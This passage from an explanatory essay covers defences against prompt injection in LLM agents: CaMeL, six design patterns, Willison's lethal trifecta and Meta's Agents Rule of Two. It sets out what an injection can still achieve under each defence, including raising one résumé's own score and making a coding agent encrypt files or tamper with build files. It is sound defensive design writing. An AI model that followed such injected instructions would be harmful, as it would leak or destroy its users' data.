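The protection depends on the policy, which somebody has to write. If the shop allows any address found in an email, the attack works again, but if it forbids all of them, the agent can't do what the employee asked. A permitted value can also be false, so a forged message could still make the agent email the right person the wrong delivery date. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that even the restricted Python has features, such as exceptions that change a program's course, which make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. *CaMeLoT* aims to verify plans before they run, using temporal logic, a formal language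 for statements about the order of events.

CaMeL doesn't replace a sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that an injection can still send out private data in a plausible email if the sandbox permits email, whereas CaMeL checks the data in each call. But if the plan for a coding task includes running a project's tests, CaMeL's policy applies only to the single call that runs them. The tests may contain any code, and only the sandbox limits what that code can do.

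### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat CaMeL as an example of one of six design patterns. All six patterns follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get a listed action chosen, if the attacker writes the request |
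| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | The quarantined model reads, and the privileged model acts | Falsify the value that the quarantined model returns |
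| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program before the data arrives, as in CaMeL | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The application deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion |

Some of the remaining gaps are serious. For résumé screening, the researchers suggest map-reduce, with one model scoring each résumé separately. Instructions injected into one résumé then can't make the model reject everyone else, but they can still raise that résumé's own score, which pushes the others down the ranking. The researchers reply that an applicant could get the same effect with a particularly good-looking résumé.

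### Rules for combining capabilities

A user who connects ready-made tools to an agent usually can't redesign it, but can decide which capabilities to combine. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally

If an agent has all three, an attacker's text can make it fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one prevents this, and Willison generally finds external communication the easiest to remove.

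The rule addresses data theft, so an agent can satisfy it and still run an attacker's code. Suppose a developer runs a coding agent without network access on a laptop that holds private files, and has it work on a stranger's project. Nothing can leave the laptop, but an instruction in the project can still make the agent run a program that encrypts the files. The agent might also alter a build file so that the attacker's code later runs on a server with network access.

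Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case. It builds on the trifecta and on a rule for Google's Chromium browser, which Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes: code should combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In Meta's version, an agent may have no more than two of the following properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
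- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as human approval. The agent on the laptop has all three, because running a program changes state.

Meta describes three ways an email assistant could comply. It could read messages only from trusted senders, which removes A, or work in a test environment without real data, which removes B. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. The draft check depends on human approval, which people give readily, and Meta mentions users who blindly confirm a warning.

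In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the addition of changing state, because his own rule covered only theft. He soon objected, also posting on Hacker News as simonw, that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, even though an agent without private data can still do harm. For example, an attacker's program on an otherwise empty rented machine could attack other computers. Meta claims only that its rule prevents the "highest impact consequences", so his objection is partly to the word "safe".

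A team can misjudge whether an agent has property B. For example, a team that checked only whether Cline's issue-sorting agent held passwords might have missed that an attacker could use the agent to tamper with the release process. Counting properties separately for each session is also risky if sessions share files such as Codex's AGENTS.md, because an injection in one session can influence another with different access, even if each session obeys the rule by itself.

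### The price in generality

Nearly all of these designs require somebody to plan every step, which is work that people largely use agents to avoid. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation. They think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and recommend agents for specific applications instead.

For many applications, the loss is small. The shop, for example, never wanted the text of a complaint to determine which tool the ticket agent uses. The researchers make a similar point about an email and calendar assistant, whose sequence of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote.

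The objection is much stronger for coding agents, which often choose the next command after reading an error message. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a coding agent sees only formal descriptions of outside code, with method names limited to perhaps 30 characters and no explanations or examples. Such an agent couldn't have audited geopy, because auditing requires reading the code.

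A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, which suggests that users value the freedom. Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents and found, according to Salerno and colleagues, that users often have to choose between burdensome approvals and automated decisions by a language model. Neither offers the kind of guarantee that CaMeL aims for. Still, when Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were about making agents bounded, observable or reversible. Many developers seem to want limits that they don't have to enforce by approving each action.

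The objection also assumes that one agent has to do everything in one place. Meta suggests that an agent could start with internet access and no private data, then switch irreversibly to internal data with communication turned off. A developer could divide the geopy audit similarly. One agent would read the library in a container with no credentials and no network, and return a report in a fixed format. The agent with access to the laptop would never see the library's files. The attacker's program might still run in the container, but there would be no credentials there to steal. It could also falsify the report, and a developer who believed it might then install the library on the laptop.
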